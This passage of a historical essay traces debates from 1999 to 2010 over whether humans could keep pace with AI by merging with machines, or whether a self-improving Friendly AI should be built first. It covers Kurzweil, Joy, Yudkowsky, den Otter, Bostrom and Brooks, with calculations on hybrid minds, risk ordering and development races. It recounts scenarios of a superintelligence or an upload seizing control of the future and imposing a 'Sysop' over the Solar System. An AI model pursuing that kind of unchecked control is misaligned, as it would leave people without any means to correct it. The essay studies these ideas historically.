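Kurzweil replied before the correction appeared. Angelica sent his reply to the extropians' list on 4 September, the day Kurzweil was due to discuss Hawking on CNN, and Kurzweil published it on his own site the next day. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) thought Hawking was essentially right about how quickly machine intelligence was advancing, but then spent several paragraphs arguing against a proposal that Hawking had not quite made.

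Kurzweil wrote that engineering people before birth would be "absurdly slow", because machines beyond the human level would have arrived by the time the first engineered generation grew up. This is Hawking's argument about the 18 years, and it is slightly overstated by Kurzweil's own dates. He had told Lanier that he expected the software around 2030, when children conceived in 2002 would have been adults for about ten years. Still, one generation of somewhat cleverer people would hardly have changed the outcome.

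His better argument was that speeding up the genetics would not help. Doctors might one day avoid the wait by altering the genes of adults, but the result would still be a brain built by DNA. Electronic circuits, he wrote, were already 100 million times faster than the electrochemical circuits that connect neurons. Machines can also share knowledge instantly, which brains cannot do because they have no port for downloading it. Engineers could improve parts of the brain's design, but he thought its basic architecture had limits that "no amount of tinkering will address". He expected brain reverse engineering to be complete within thirty years, after which machines would combine human talents with their own.

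The figure of 100 million looks high. At Kurzweil's 200 calculations a second for each connection in the brain, it implies 20 billion a second for a circuit. The fastest desktop processors of 2001 ran at about two billion cycles a second, although a single transistor can switch faster than a whole processor. A factor of ten makes no difference to his case. It matters more that he was comparing single components, because the brain's connections all work at once. By his estimate or Moravec's, together they could still do far more than any desktop computer of the time. Neurons are weakest at work that must be done one step at a time.

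Kurzweil agreed with Hawking about connecting brains to computers, which he called desirable and inevitable and had recommended for years. He wanted to use nanobots, which would spread throughout the brain, whereas an implant touches it at only one or a few points. He thought experiments had already shown that electronics and neurons could communicate. He expected the nanobots to add "many trillions" of new connections and link the mind closely to nonbiological forms of thought. When he later saw what Hawking had really said, Kurzweil remarked that it was closer to his own thinking.

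### A couple of additional decades

Kurzweil conceded that even with the nanobots, people would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. His reason, which he credited to Moravec, was that the hybrid brain would ultimately be 99.999…% nonbiological and the biological part would become "pretty trivial".

He did not show a calculation, but a simple one gives a similar date. Suppose that the biological and machine parts of a mind start out equal, that the biological part stays as it is, and that the machine part doubles every 18 months. After t years, the machine's share of the whole is

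1 − 1 / (1 + 2^(t/1.5)).

This reaches 99.999 per cent when 2^(t/1.5) is 99,999, which takes 24.9 years.

| Years after the parts were equal | Machine part as a multiple of the biological part | Machine share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 102 | 99.0% |
| 15 | 1,024 | 99.90% |
| 20 | 10,321 | 99.990% |
| 25 | 104,032 | 99.999% |

After the first decade, every five years adds roughly another nine to the machine's percentage share. If somebody connected a brain to a $1,000 computer as soon as the two were equal, which Kurzweil expected between 2020 and 2025, the hybrid would be 99.999 per cent machine between 2045 and 2050. With a doubling every year, which Kurzweil thought closer to the truth, reaching that share would take about 17 years instead of 25.

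Kurzweil's own description of the nanobots makes it doubtful that the human and machine parts would even start out equal. Ten trillion new connections would be only a tenth as many as the brain already has. But if each ran 100 million times as fast, together they would do ten million times as much computing as the brain, so the machine part would do 99.99999 per cent of the hybrid's computing from the start.

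By these percentages, a merged human never falls behind a separate AI with the same machine hardware, because the hybrid has everything the AI has plus a brain. The brain gives the hybrid twice the AI's capacity at the start and about one part in 100,000 more after 25 years. Kurzweil's concession therefore needs a further reason, some way in which the brain holds the machine back. The most likely one is the slowness of neurons, which he had already complained about.

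### Neurons as the slow step

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The same reasoning applies to a hybrid mind. Let f be the fraction of the serial steps (those that have to wait for the result of the step before) that still pass through neurons, and let the machine perform the other steps k times as fast. The whole mind then runs faster than an unaided brain by a factor of

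1 / (f + (1 − f)/k).

If a tenth of the steps pass through neurons, the hybrid's speedup can never exceed ten, however large k becomes. With Kurzweil's k of 100 million, a problem that would take an unaided person ten hours would take the hybrid an hour, nearly all of it spent on the neural steps. A separate AI going through the same steps would finish in less than a thousandth of a second. Eighteen months later the AI would take half as long, while the hybrid would still take an hour.

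Relying less on the neurons still leaves the hybrid far slower than the AI unless it hardly uses them at all. If one step in a thousand passes through them, the hybrid is at most a thousand times as fast as a person and still about 100,000 times slower than the AI. To reach even half the AI's speed, it can send only about one step in 100 million through the brain. This limit would apply from the start, since electronics was already that much faster than neurons in 2001. So Kurzweil's claim that merged humans would keep pace for two decades assumes that the machine part hardly ever has to wait for the brain.

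Merged humans may be able to keep pace, because neurons cause a delay only when something depends on their answer. A brain could enjoy the results in the background without slowing anything down. But the steps most worth keeping in the brain, such as understanding a proposal and deciding whether to go ahead with it, are probably the ones the machine would have to wait for. People who insist on making those decisions themselves will be slow. If they leave them to the machine part because its decisions are better, they are doing what Kaczynski predicted, even though the machine is inside their own heads.

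Subscribers to the extropians' list saw the problem at once. J. R. Molloy thought it was sad that another great brain had succumbed to "the myth of the monstrous machine", and complained that Hawking had ignored how much faster AI would develop than DNA. Zero Powers, replying on 5 September, defended Hawking and suggested that he wanted a kind of symbiosis. Powers thought the brain had something to offer, since it can keep working after a stroke, whereas a computer that crashes loses any unsaved work. But he imagined that machines would acquire these advantages too, and that the biological brain would then add only "slowness". People would have to cross over and abandon it or be left behind.

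This means uploading, which removes the limit by replacing the neurons but brings back the doubt about whether the upload is the same person. Even an upload might not keep pace for long, because a faithful copy would inherit the architecture that Kurzweil thought tinkering could not fix. An AI designed from scratch, on equally fast hardware, need not have the same faults. The upload could remove them by redesigning itself, but it would become less and less like the original person.

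### What remains of merger as a reply to obsolescence

More had offered merger as a lasting way to avoid conflict with the machines, but on Kurzweil's figures it would work only until around 2050. A delay of two decades could still be valuable, though Kurzweil did not make this argument. People would build the first superhuman machines during that time, and builders who could follow what those machines were doing would have a better chance of making them safe.

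Kurzweil also wrote that all this advancing intelligence is "derivative of biological human intelligence", because it comes from the thinking that people put into their technology and from the design of the human mind, which engineers would copy from the brain. He therefore described the outcome as the human-technology civilisation taking its next step in evolution. He did not regard strong AI (AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence) as something to avoid.

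Kurzweil's point is fair as a statement about where machine intelligence would come from, but it doesn't answer someone who fears being overtaken. A company's new product may derive from the work of the people it puts out of a job. Moravec had called his robots humanity's offspring and still expected them to succeed us. If descent from human thought is enough to make machines the next step for human civilisation, then Joy's robot species qualifies too. Joy had denied in his essay that robots would be our children in any sense. Kurzweil gave a reason to disagree, but Joy could have accepted it and been just as worried.

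Kurzweil added that people could shape this destiny to reflect human values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are". Joy had made relinquishment depend on whether people could agree, as a species, on what they wanted, and More had ridiculed him for it. Kurzweil's hope for the period after mid-century seems to need the same kind of agreement, and perhaps a more detailed one, because people can agree not to build something without agreeing on what is good.

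Kurzweil may not have held to the concession. On 27 April 2002, at a Foresight Institute gathering, he debated "BioFuture vs. MachineFuture" with Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA. *Arguments for a Green AND Gray Future* (Kurzweil, 2002) predicted a golden age of biotechnology in the first two decades of the century and a future both biological and mechanical. According to Yudkowsky's account of the debate, included in a post by Samantha Atkins to the extropians' list, Kurzweil ended up arguing that humans and machines would be integrated throughout and that AI "would never pull ahead". Stock, the advocate of biology, argued that pure AIs would have a tremendous advantage, which Yudkowsky thought much more sensible.

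Yudkowsky was hardly neutral, but the two positions attributed to Kurzweil are closer than they look. If the hybrid is almost entirely machine and seldom has to wait for its neurons, no AI pulls ahead of it, because it is for practical purposes an AI itself. The 99.999 per cent figure had raised the question of whether that counts as people keeping up.

### Kurzweil and Joy at the end of 2001

On 7 December 2001 Joy and Kurzweil recorded a programme together for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. The published description of the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001) consists of questions for the two men: what the world will be like if machines surpass us in intelligence, whether the technologies that make such machines possible are dangerous in themselves, and whether we should embrace this future or try to stop it. (Gina Miller, who told the extropians' list about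 the programme the following May, took 6 May 2002 for the date of filming, but the earlier date is the Hoover Institution's own.)

Kurzweil had answered much the same questions 18 days before, on a panel at Washington National Cathedral with Joy, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the theologian Anne Foerst. In *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, Kurzweil (2001) disagreed with Joy's view that defence is necessarily weaker than offence. He argued that people who imagine future weapons released on today's unprepared world will naturally conclude that we are doomed, but that defences will have evolved by then too. He said the computer viruses of 2001 would have done far more harm to the networks of six or seven years earlier.

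This is a useful correction to how people think about distant dangers, but it assumes that somebody pays for the defences in time. Kurzweil evidently saw this, because he made a proposal absent from his earlier replies to Joy. He wanted a national programme to develop defences and ethical standards for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with a budget equal to those of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health combined, or roughly $25 billion a year. The programme would match every dollar spent on new technology with a dollar for protection against it. *Kurzweil proposes national defense program for genetic, nanotechnology and robotics technologies* (2001), a report on his website KurzweilAI, contrasted this with Joy's call to relinquish broad areas of technology and McKibben's suggestion that the world might already have enough of it.

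Equal budgets do not guarantee equal speed. If stopping an engineered disease costs a hundred times as much as making one, matching the spending dollar for dollar is far too little. It might be more than enough where one good precaution, such as a replicator that cannot live without an artificial fuel, prevents a whole class of accidents. Still, a government could have adopted the proposal the next year, whereas Joy's relinquishment needed a treaty and More's absorption needed technology that did not exist. The proposal also came two months after the attacks of 11 September, which had made it easier to ask for money for defence.

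Merger came up at the cathedral only when someone asked Kurzweil about the worth of a "post-biological" world. He said it would be "in high gear" by 2030, and that nobody would then be able to walk into a room and separate the humans from the machines. As evidence that it had begun, he cited a deaf friend who could use the telephone thanks to a cochlear implant, and patients with Parkinson's disease who could move again. These devices restore abilities that most people have, so they are not evidence that anyone can add new ones. And even if the line between humans and machines blurred, we could not infer anything from that about machines with no person in them.

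In a discussion printed in Partisan Review as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil estimated that about ten thousand articles had appeared about Joy's essay, and said that organisers often paired the two of them as the pessimist and the optimist. In *The Human Machine Merger*, he insisted that they shared a vision of what was coming. They agreed about the speed of the machines, which may be why their debates dwelt so much on attack and defence.

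In the Partisan Review discussion, Kurzweil granted that killer robots might come in several decades and that "super AIs" might stop being friendly to us. He again took comfort from the defences against software viruses. But the people who wrote those defences were at least as clever as the people who wrote the viruses, and far cleverer than the viruses themselves. Defenders against a hostile AI would have to keep up with it, and Kurzweil had written in September that even people with nanobots in their brains would manage that only until about 2050.

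## The singularitarians who wanted AI first, 1999–2008

Yudkowsky, who was trying to build a singularitarian movement in 2000, doubted that humans would ever keep pace with AI by merging with machines. He expected superhuman AI to arrive decades before uploading, in which case merging could not protect anyone from the first superhuman AI.

### The extropians' argument of 1999

Yudkowsky had debated this with other extropians nine months before Joy's essay. He planned to build a seed AI, one that improves its own design, and hope that it would be kind to humans. On 22 July 1999 a subscriber called den Otter called this reckless to the point of being suicidal. Den Otter wanted to develop uploading instead, and then upload everyone in the project at the same moment. The next day Hughes (1999) quoted the proposal with approval in *IA vs. AI was*. He wrote that he had been promoting intelligence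 amplification (IA) all along, and that he and den Otter seemed to be in the minority.

Yudkowsky replied within the hour with a list of dates. He expected nanotechnology to become possible in 2015, AI beyond the human level in 2020, uploading in 2040, and uploading for the average person in 2060. The dates assumed the current rate of progress and no Singularity in the meantime, which he abbreviated as "CRNS". Anyone who wanted to upload everybody together would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, stop him from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. Den Otter answered that only a first wave of people had to upload, which meant preventing the war for 25 years and the AI for 20. Den Otter thought that holding AI back for that long would be very hard but feasible.

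When Yudkowsky imagined the future without himself in it, he wrote on 1 August, he got "nanowar before AI before uploading". He was trying to speed up AI because it was the first desirable item in that sequence. If uploading had come first, he would have been a big fan of uploading and treated AI as a toy. In another message that day, he said that programming an AI was "easier than uploading", not that it would be easy.

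Den Otter challenged Yudkowsky's dates. Yudkowsky had taken 2040 as the date for uploading from a paper by Merkle on analysing the structure of the brain, but according to den Otter, Merkle had extrapolated conventional technology and left out nanotechnology. Yudkowsky also expected engineers to develop nearly everything Drexler had described within a year of the first assembler, which made it hard to explain why uploading would take another 25 years. Den Otter guessed that uploading might be feasible by 2020, at the same time as AI. The objection was strong and left little reason to expect a gap of twenty years. It did not show that superhuman uploads would arrive in time, however, because scanning a brain is easier than safely improving the mind in it.

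Yudkowsky wanted AI first, but his own timetable put nanotechnology in 2015 and AI in 2020. Den Otter pointed out that those five years would be ample time to wipe out civilisation. Yudkowsky knew this, and said that trying to finish the later technology first was reducing his chance of success to thirty-something percent.

They also disagreed about which mind to trust. Den Otter thought that people could hide from nanomachines, fight them or escape into space, whereas a superhuman AI would leave no room for error. Yudkowsky granted that he did not know whether superintelligences would be benevolent. He put the chance at 50 per cent, because the arguments conflicted so badly that he might as well flip a coin, and at 10 per cent on extremely pessimistic assumptions. He then compared the 10 per cent with an "extremely optimistic" 1 per cent chance that den Otter would be among the first six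 people to upload, and concluded that AI was the better bet by a factor of ten. The comparison is unfair, because the first figure is the chance that AI would be benevolent to everybody and the second is the chance that one man would upload early. Den Otter reasonably asked why the first wave should be six people rather than 6,000.

Yudkowsky's better argument against uploads was that human minds did not evolve to tolerate changes to their architecture, so a person who tried to become superintelligent ran a high risk of going insane. He said he would rather trust an AI than an upload or himself. He also thought that nobody could make a faithful transition from human to superintelligence without help from something already superhuman, which would mean that AI had to come first, regardless of when each technology was expected to arrive.

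Max More joined the thread briefly, on den Otter's side. He favoured augmenting humans over building independent superintelligences, and wanted to "*become* something better" rather than be superseded by it. But he was not sure how much anyone could influence the relative pace of the two kinds of research. His reply to Joy ten months later depended on that relative pace, but he had dropped the doubt.

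In 1999 Yudkowsky already wanted AI first, but he was not yet looking for protection and had not decided that AI had to be safe. Den Otter asked him whether a "pure" singularitarian was someone who wanted a Singularity as soon as possible, almost regardless of the consequences, or for its own sake, and he answered "Yep." He had declared that his first allegiance was not to humanity, and he said it was not his job to care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them. The definition of a singularitarian that he published in January 2000 was much milder and included a requirement to share humanity's fate.

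### Friendly AI before nanotechnology

By 2001 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit. That February, when some extropians were making fun of Joy for writing about the perfection of extreme evil, Yudkowsky told them that Joy was perfectly right and that all the threats he described were "more or less real". But he objected to Joy's remedies, which he called unworkable and attributed to a permanent state of future shock.

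In June, Yudkowsky published his alternative in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Most of it is a design for a Friendly AI, his term for an AI that would stay benevolent as it improved itself, but the last chapter is about policy. It begins with a warning about how people compare risks. Someone who finds every risk of extinction equally unacceptable may prefer a plan with an alleged 5 per cent chance of avoiding danger altogether, and a 90 per cent risk of extinction otherwise, to a plan that certainly carries a 20 per cent risk. The first plan is far worse, since its overall risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent. It would need about a 78 per cent chance of avoiding danger to be the better choice. Yudkowsky invented these figures to illustrate the mistake and did not estimate the actual risk from a Friendly AI project, so a supporter of relinquishment could accept the arithmetic and dispute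 the 20 per cent.

He argued for building AI before nanotechnology because a Friendly AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, whereas safe nanotechnology would do much less to help them deal with AI. A Friendly AI working as a researcher, for example, could develop defences enthusiastically and refuse to develop weapons. He also believed that AI was the safer of the two, but called this logically irrelevant to his argument.

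A little algebra shows how strong the argument is. Let a be the chance that AI destroys humanity and n the chance that nanotechnology does. Suppose that a Friendly AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology completely, and that surviving nanotechnology does nothing about AI. Then the chance of surviving both is

1 − a if AI comes first, and (1 − n)(1 − a) if nanotechnology comes first.

AI first is always better, even if AI is much the more dangerous technology.

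This argument assumes that a, the risk from AI, is the same in both cases. But Yudkowsky thought he had to hurry to build AI before nanotechnology arrived, and people who hurry make mistakes. If a is 50 per cent without hurry and n, the risk from nanotechnology, is 20 per cent, waiting gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, so AI first is a mistake if haste raises a above 60 per cent. If n is 50 per cent, haste could raise a to 75 per cent before waiting became preferable. The case for hurrying therefore depends on nanotechnology being very dangerous. Yudkowsky believed it was, and in 1999 had called a nuclear or nanotechnological war nearly inevitable given enough time. He had no way of checking, because Drexler's assembler had never existed.

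### Computing power and the skill needed for AI

Kurzweil and Moravec expected AI to arrive at about the time a rising curve of computing power crossed the level of the human brain. Yudkowsky pictured a line showing how intelligent researchers need to be to create an AI, which falls as more computing power makes the problem easier. Beneath it is a row of peaks, one for each of the best current AI projects, and AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak.

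In his view, more computing power would not make it any easier to build an AI that was friendly. That was a problem of architecture and depth of understanding, and faster chips do not supply either. He listed five things that would determine how the race went:

- the intelligence required to create AI, which falls as computing power grows;
- the intelligence required to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which stays the same;
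- the intelligence required to apply such a theory;
- the intelligence required to accept that Friendliness is necessary;
- how much differences in researchers' intelligence affect progress, compared with differences in funding and with luck.

He thought that in 2001 creating an AI took more genius than making it friendly, so anyone who could do the first could hopefully do the second. This safeguard would disappear as computers improved. Any good hacker might be able to build an AI, and eventually somebody might create one by accident. He suggested that such an accident could happen on a single machine with a thousand times the power of a human brain. IBM was planning a machine for 2005 that could perform 10^15 operations a second. If the largest machines doubled in power every year after that, they would pass the power of a thousand brains in about 2012 by Moravec's estimate of the brain's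 power, and in about 2019 by Kurzweil's.

Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AI should come as soon as possible after computers became powerful enough for it, and that slowing it down relative to computing power was dangerous. But he moved too quickly from one kind of delay to another. Delaying AI while research on Friendliness continued might help a great deal, even though delaying the research itself would not, because people would have more years to work on a problem of the same difficulty. His real objection to such a delay was that he did not think anyone could impose it.

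His hope that the cleverest researchers would also be the careful ones was shaky too, because he himself had listed the ability to build minds separately from the ability to notice that a mind is dangerous.

### Joy's "we" and selective support

More had objected that six billion people would never agree to give up a useful technology. Yudkowsky saw the same problem in Joy's repeated statement that "we" must relinquish these technologies, which assumes a social unity that humanity does not have. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, Yudkowsky wrote, "we" could end world hunger or turn every nation into a liberal democracy, and a lot more easily.

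He thought that, at best, most countries might adopt a policy against AI. Moore's law would meanwhile continue, bringing AI within reach of the countries that had not complied, then smaller factions, then a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computing should first try to get every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

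This objection is more damaging than More's. Joy had not said whether people should also give up faster computers. If they kept them, a ban on AI would become harder to enforce every year. Yudkowsky did think relinquishment could help keep a technology rare. A sufficient backlash, for instance, might confine human cloning to a few secretive and expensive clinics. But he thought relinquishment would not work for what he called catalytic technologies, such as AI and nanotechnology, because the aim there is to stop anyone from ever developing them.

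Yudkowsky admitted that a ban might still delay AI by a few years, but said this made sense only if the delay was worth having a noncompliant state or faction build it first. The delay might be worth that if people could make enough progress on Friendliness in the meantime. He expected very little progress, because a political movement strong enough to ban AI would also cripple the academic exchange of ideas about Friendliness and push every AI project out of public view.

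He opposed regulation for a related reason. An inspector can fairly easily check whether a nanomachine encrypts its own blueprint, as the Foresight guidelines recommend, but would find it much harder to check whether an AI's programmers are deceiving themselves about what they are teaching it. He did not believe anyone could write a law that was verifiable in court and also guaranteed a Friendly AI. He expected legislators to choose rules that sounded absolute, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and he preferred informal pressure from people who understood the subject.

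His own policy was "selective support". He wrote that the best way to change the relative rates of technological development is almost always to pick the technology you like and try to accelerate it. He argued that a ban has no effect until its supporters have enough political power to impose it, but even the first dollar spent on supporting a technology can do some good. The Singularity Institute and its supporters followed this strategy by starting a Friendly AI project and trying to persuade other projects to adopt Friendly AI theory.

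Selective support works well for vaccines, because vaccine research mostly produces vaccines, but it suits Friendly AI much less. Yudkowsky predicted that even a rushed project would spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly. He meant this to be reassuring, since a careful project would then lose little time to a careless one. But it also means that over 90 per cent of the work on a Friendly AI is general AI work, which careless projects can copy. Speeding up the whole project would therefore barely change how fast Friendly AI advances relative to other AI. To change that, a supporter would have to fund the work on friendliness specifically, or keep the rest secret.

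He conceded that Friendliness, otherwise a small part of the work, would become most of it if programmers had enough spare computing power to evolve an AI by brute force. Any project that skipped it would then win. He thought humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred. If each had a 5 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that none did would be about 60 per cent with ten projects and 0.6 per cent with a hundred. Selective support would then depend on everybody cooperating, which is also the weakness of Joy's "we".

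### Uploading as a later choice

Yudkowsky's plan did include uploading, but only after the dangerous part was over. If a Friendly AI rapidly became superintelligent, he wrote, it might first develop nanotechnology by the quickest available route, then build or become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the Solar System that would prevent anyone from harming anyone else. It would then send nanobots across the Earth. Everyone could choose to upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, stay on Earth as a biological human, or stay temporarily while they decided.

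Kurzweil expected nanobots to come first and superhuman intelligence to grow out of the merger of humans and machines. In Yudkowsky's account, superhuman AI comes first, develops the nanobots and offers people the chance to catch up with it. People would therefore have to survive the AI's arrival before they could merge with machines, so merging could not help them survive it.

Yudkowsky's plan to build AI first avoids several of the problems with merging as a defence. Nobody has to keep pace with the machines, and six billion people do not have to agree to join them, because those who refuse are as safe as those who accept. Yudkowsky adopted the name "pedestrians" for people who refuse, because pedestrians are slow but drivers are still not allowed to run them over. Humans also do not have to invent brain-repairing nanobots before somebody else invents grey goo.

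The drawback is that everything depends on one AI. More wanted people to become powerful enough to look after themselves, but this plan would leave them defenseless against the Sysop if its programmers made a mistake. Yudkowsky thought the alternative was worse. If each new superintelligence founded its own independent community, most might be good, but eventually one would be an aggressor, and one is enough to start a war. The same argument applies to a world of merged humans, each as powerful as a superintelligence, because they could keep up with the machines and still attack each other.

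Yudkowsky presented the Sysop as his personal opinion, to be dropped if it rested on a factual mistake, and said that programmers should not build it into an AI as a goal.

### Bostrom and the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was working on the same problem. In May 2001, a month before *Creating Friendly AI*, he announced a paper to the extropians' list and thanked Joy in it for discussions. In the published version, *Existential Risks* (2002), he agreed that bans have limits. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that replicate in the natural environment could end humanity.

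Bostrom wrote that people can affect how quickly they develop various technologies and perhaps in what order, though how far they can do so "depends on how we define 'we'". His policy, which he called differential technological development, was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. Researchers should have vaccines and sensors before anyone has new biological weapons, and nanotechnological defences before many independent powers can attack with nanotechnology.

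Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, wanted superintelligence developed before nanotechnology. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that having it early would help with other dangers. It would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the period between the first dangerous replicator and an adequate defence. If that period is ten years at the ordinary pace and a superintelligence makes everything ten times as fast, people are exposed for only one year, and fewer lone killers will act in one year than in ten.

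His policy was broader than selective support, and closer to Joy's. It included slowing technology down, and he thought a coalition of states might have to restrict the use of assemblers until defences were ready, by force if some countries refused. He was also more open to humans merging with machines. He recommended intelligence augmentation to reduce a wide range of risks, and said it might be better after all for nanotechnology to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading.

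But Bostrom did not regard uploading as safe. An upload could make itself more intelligent, use that intelligence to find further improvements, and leave everyone else at roughly the human level. If it then stopped others from uploading, the future would reflect the preferences of one egoist. Den Otter's simultaneous uploading was meant to prevent something like this, but Yudkowsky had put the chance of uploading six million people and then keeping them in step at "Ze-ro". Hanson (1994), in *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST*, had considered an outcome with many uploads, in which they copy themselves cheaply and quickly, wages fall and total wealth rises. People who upload late would have little protection in either outcome.

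### AI against enhancement in 2008

Yudkowsky (2008) compared the two routes most fully in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter he had drafted by August 2006 for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. He imagined someone nervous about AI who would like scientists to scan human beings into computers, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgrade them until they are superintelligent, before anyone builds an AI. Yudkowsky asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, so that nobody would grow attached to an option that did not exist.

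He thought it very unlikely. A computer that simulates a brain in full detail needs far more power than the brain itself, because it has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thinking. The scan would probably need nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all living human brains combined. Researchers would have had extremely detailed pictures of working neural circuits for years before scans were good enough to run, and would have learned a lot from them. Upgrading the upload would require an excellent understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. By then, somebody would have had more than enough computing power and knowledge to build an AI.

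Yudkowsky compared enhancing humans to modifying a bird. Building a Boeing 747 from scratch is hard, but he thought it easier than scaling up an existing bird or grafting jet engines onto one. Vinge had argued in 1993 that starting from humans ought to be easier. Both can be right, depending on how far the enhancement goes. Giving a person a better interface to a computer is easier than building an AI and gives modest results quickly. Turning a person into a superintelligence means redesigning the brain, which removes the advantage Vinge saw in starting from humans.

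Yudkowsky also argued that drugs might make some people cleverer, but would not make anyone substantially cleverer than Einstein. He suggested that finding an extremely clever person to work on the problem might be a better use of time. This somewhat understates the value of enhancement, since a thousand more people of Nobel Prize standard could do a lot for a field that had hardly any researchers. But it is a good reply to anyone who expects ordinary enhancement to match a superhuman AI.

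Enhancement had safety problems too. The brain is easy to upset, and the further someone moved it from its natural design, the greater the danger of insanity. An enhanced person who turned out to be evil might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. But a kind human already has all the moral complexity that the designers of an AI would have to work out and put in. Yudkowsky did not claim much confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and said he might switch jobs if somebody found an enhancement technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter.

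Yudkowsky had always had some sympathy for research on human enhancement. In the 1999 thread he called uploading pretty much a waste of time but "neurohacking", or altering the brain directly, a good thing. He had written a guide to intelligence enhancement, and he offered den Otter advice, brain scans and genetic material for an enhancement project. He saw enhancement as a means to AI, because he expected people with enhanced minds to come round to his view. In December 2002 he said he would like to see organisations pursue it and would give them all his ideas. He thought they would need at least $100 million a year and a way to resolve the legal problems with the American drug regulator. Humanity was not paying enough attention to support that, he wrote, and computers were still getting faster under Moore's law. A reader later quoted these remarks in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own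 Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

In the chapter he said he had considered both AI and human enhancement at the start of his career and chose AI mainly because he did not expect useful enhancement to arrive in time. He also thought that working on Friendly AI would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancement, but that waiting for enhanced humans to solve the problem could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier.

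The chapter also sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Speeding up a good technology needs only a local effort, slowing down a bad one needs a majority, and stopping one altogether tends to need everybody's cooperation, which he considered impossible to get. He did not apply this to merger, but the same problem arises there. One person can work on brain interfaces without anyone's permission, but merger protects people only if every AI project in the world stays behind until the interfaces are ready. Den Otter had acknowledged this and asked for twenty years.

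### What the case took from self-improvement and Friendliness

Most of this reasoning would be much weaker without self-improvement. If AIs became more capable only as fast as engineers built better chips, the first one would have a modest lead, other projects would catch up, and enhanced humans who arrived ten years late might still have some influence. No single AI could then police the Solar System. Yudkowsky's chapter instead describes an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person, and so does about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. If it can use that time to improve itself and develop nanotechnology, the character of the first such mind could determine the outcome for everyone. A lead of a few months would be as decisive as a lead of decades, and Kurzweil's two decades of keeping pace would end almost at once.

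Yudkowsky thought that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but said he could not calculate this from any confirmed theory. If Lanier was right that a system able to change quickly can change only a little, such jumps would be less likely. Yudkowsky wanted a plan that would do no harm if no jump came, and he thought people could in that case switch to making most AIs friendly. This reasoning is sensible for research on Friendliness, but it doesn't apply to his earlier wish to hurry AI itself, because hurrying would leave everyone less time to prepare whether or not a jump came.

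Self-improvement also makes errors far more dangerous. Den Otter had warned in 1999 that the first program would certainly contain bugs, and that an AI rewriting itself could amplify them in unpredictable and disastrous ways. Because one slightly careless project could kill everybody through the same process that would let a careful one save them, the argument for building AI first depends on how hard it is to be careful.

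In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that making an AI Friendly would add a tenth or less to the rest of the work. If a careless project needed twenty years, a careful one would need at most 22, and a somewhat better team could make up the difference. By 2008 he no longer wrote as if Friendliness were a small addition. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate module, because doing the right thing "is the AI". It ruled out a large share of possible designs. He had noticed that other people trying to build general AI wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems, which made it seem less likely that the most capable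 researchers would also be the most careful, as he had hoped.

This answers Legg's suggestion that AI could come first and Friendliness be fitted later, but it makes the race harder to win. If a careful project has to avoid most of the methods that work, it may need forty years where a careless one needs twenty, and no plausible difference in talent would close that gap. The chapter warned that the most powerful existing techniques, such as neural networks, were basically incompatible with Friendly AI as he then saw it. In the worst case, researchers would have to redo three decades of work.

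In 2001 Yudkowsky had recommended selective support, which meant accelerating the technology you prefer, but in the later chapter he doubted that money could accelerate Friendly AI very much. If a large foundation offered a hundred million dollars, he expected a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals and produce mostly false solutions. People who could make real progress might need ten years of training first. Money would speed up ordinary AI far more easily. He had also already said that enhancement research needed about a hundred million dollars a year to get started.

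He had rejected enhancement because it would probably arrive after AI. But if Friendliness would also arrive after AI, timing was no longer a reason to prefer working on one over the other. He conceded in the chapter that successful enhancement would make Friendly AI easier, and he gave that possibility much more weight in later years.

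## Merger worked out and criticised, 2002–2010

Yudkowsky had rejected merger as a defence because he expected AI to arrive first. Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and was outside the singularitarian movement, expected merger to come first. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he argued that robots would never displace people, because people would already have taken the robots' technology into their bodies.

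### Brooks and the robot-people

Reporters kept asking Brooks what would happen when his robots became really smart. Brooks (2000), in *People are Morphing into Machines*, replied that there would be no unmodified people left for the robots to take over from. Thousands of deaf people already heard through cochlear implants, surgeons were testing retina chips in blind people, and a double amputee in his laboratory walked on prototype robot legs. He thought schools might soon have to stop pupils from switching on neural Internet connections during college entrance tests, and that not long afterwards pupils might have no chance without them.

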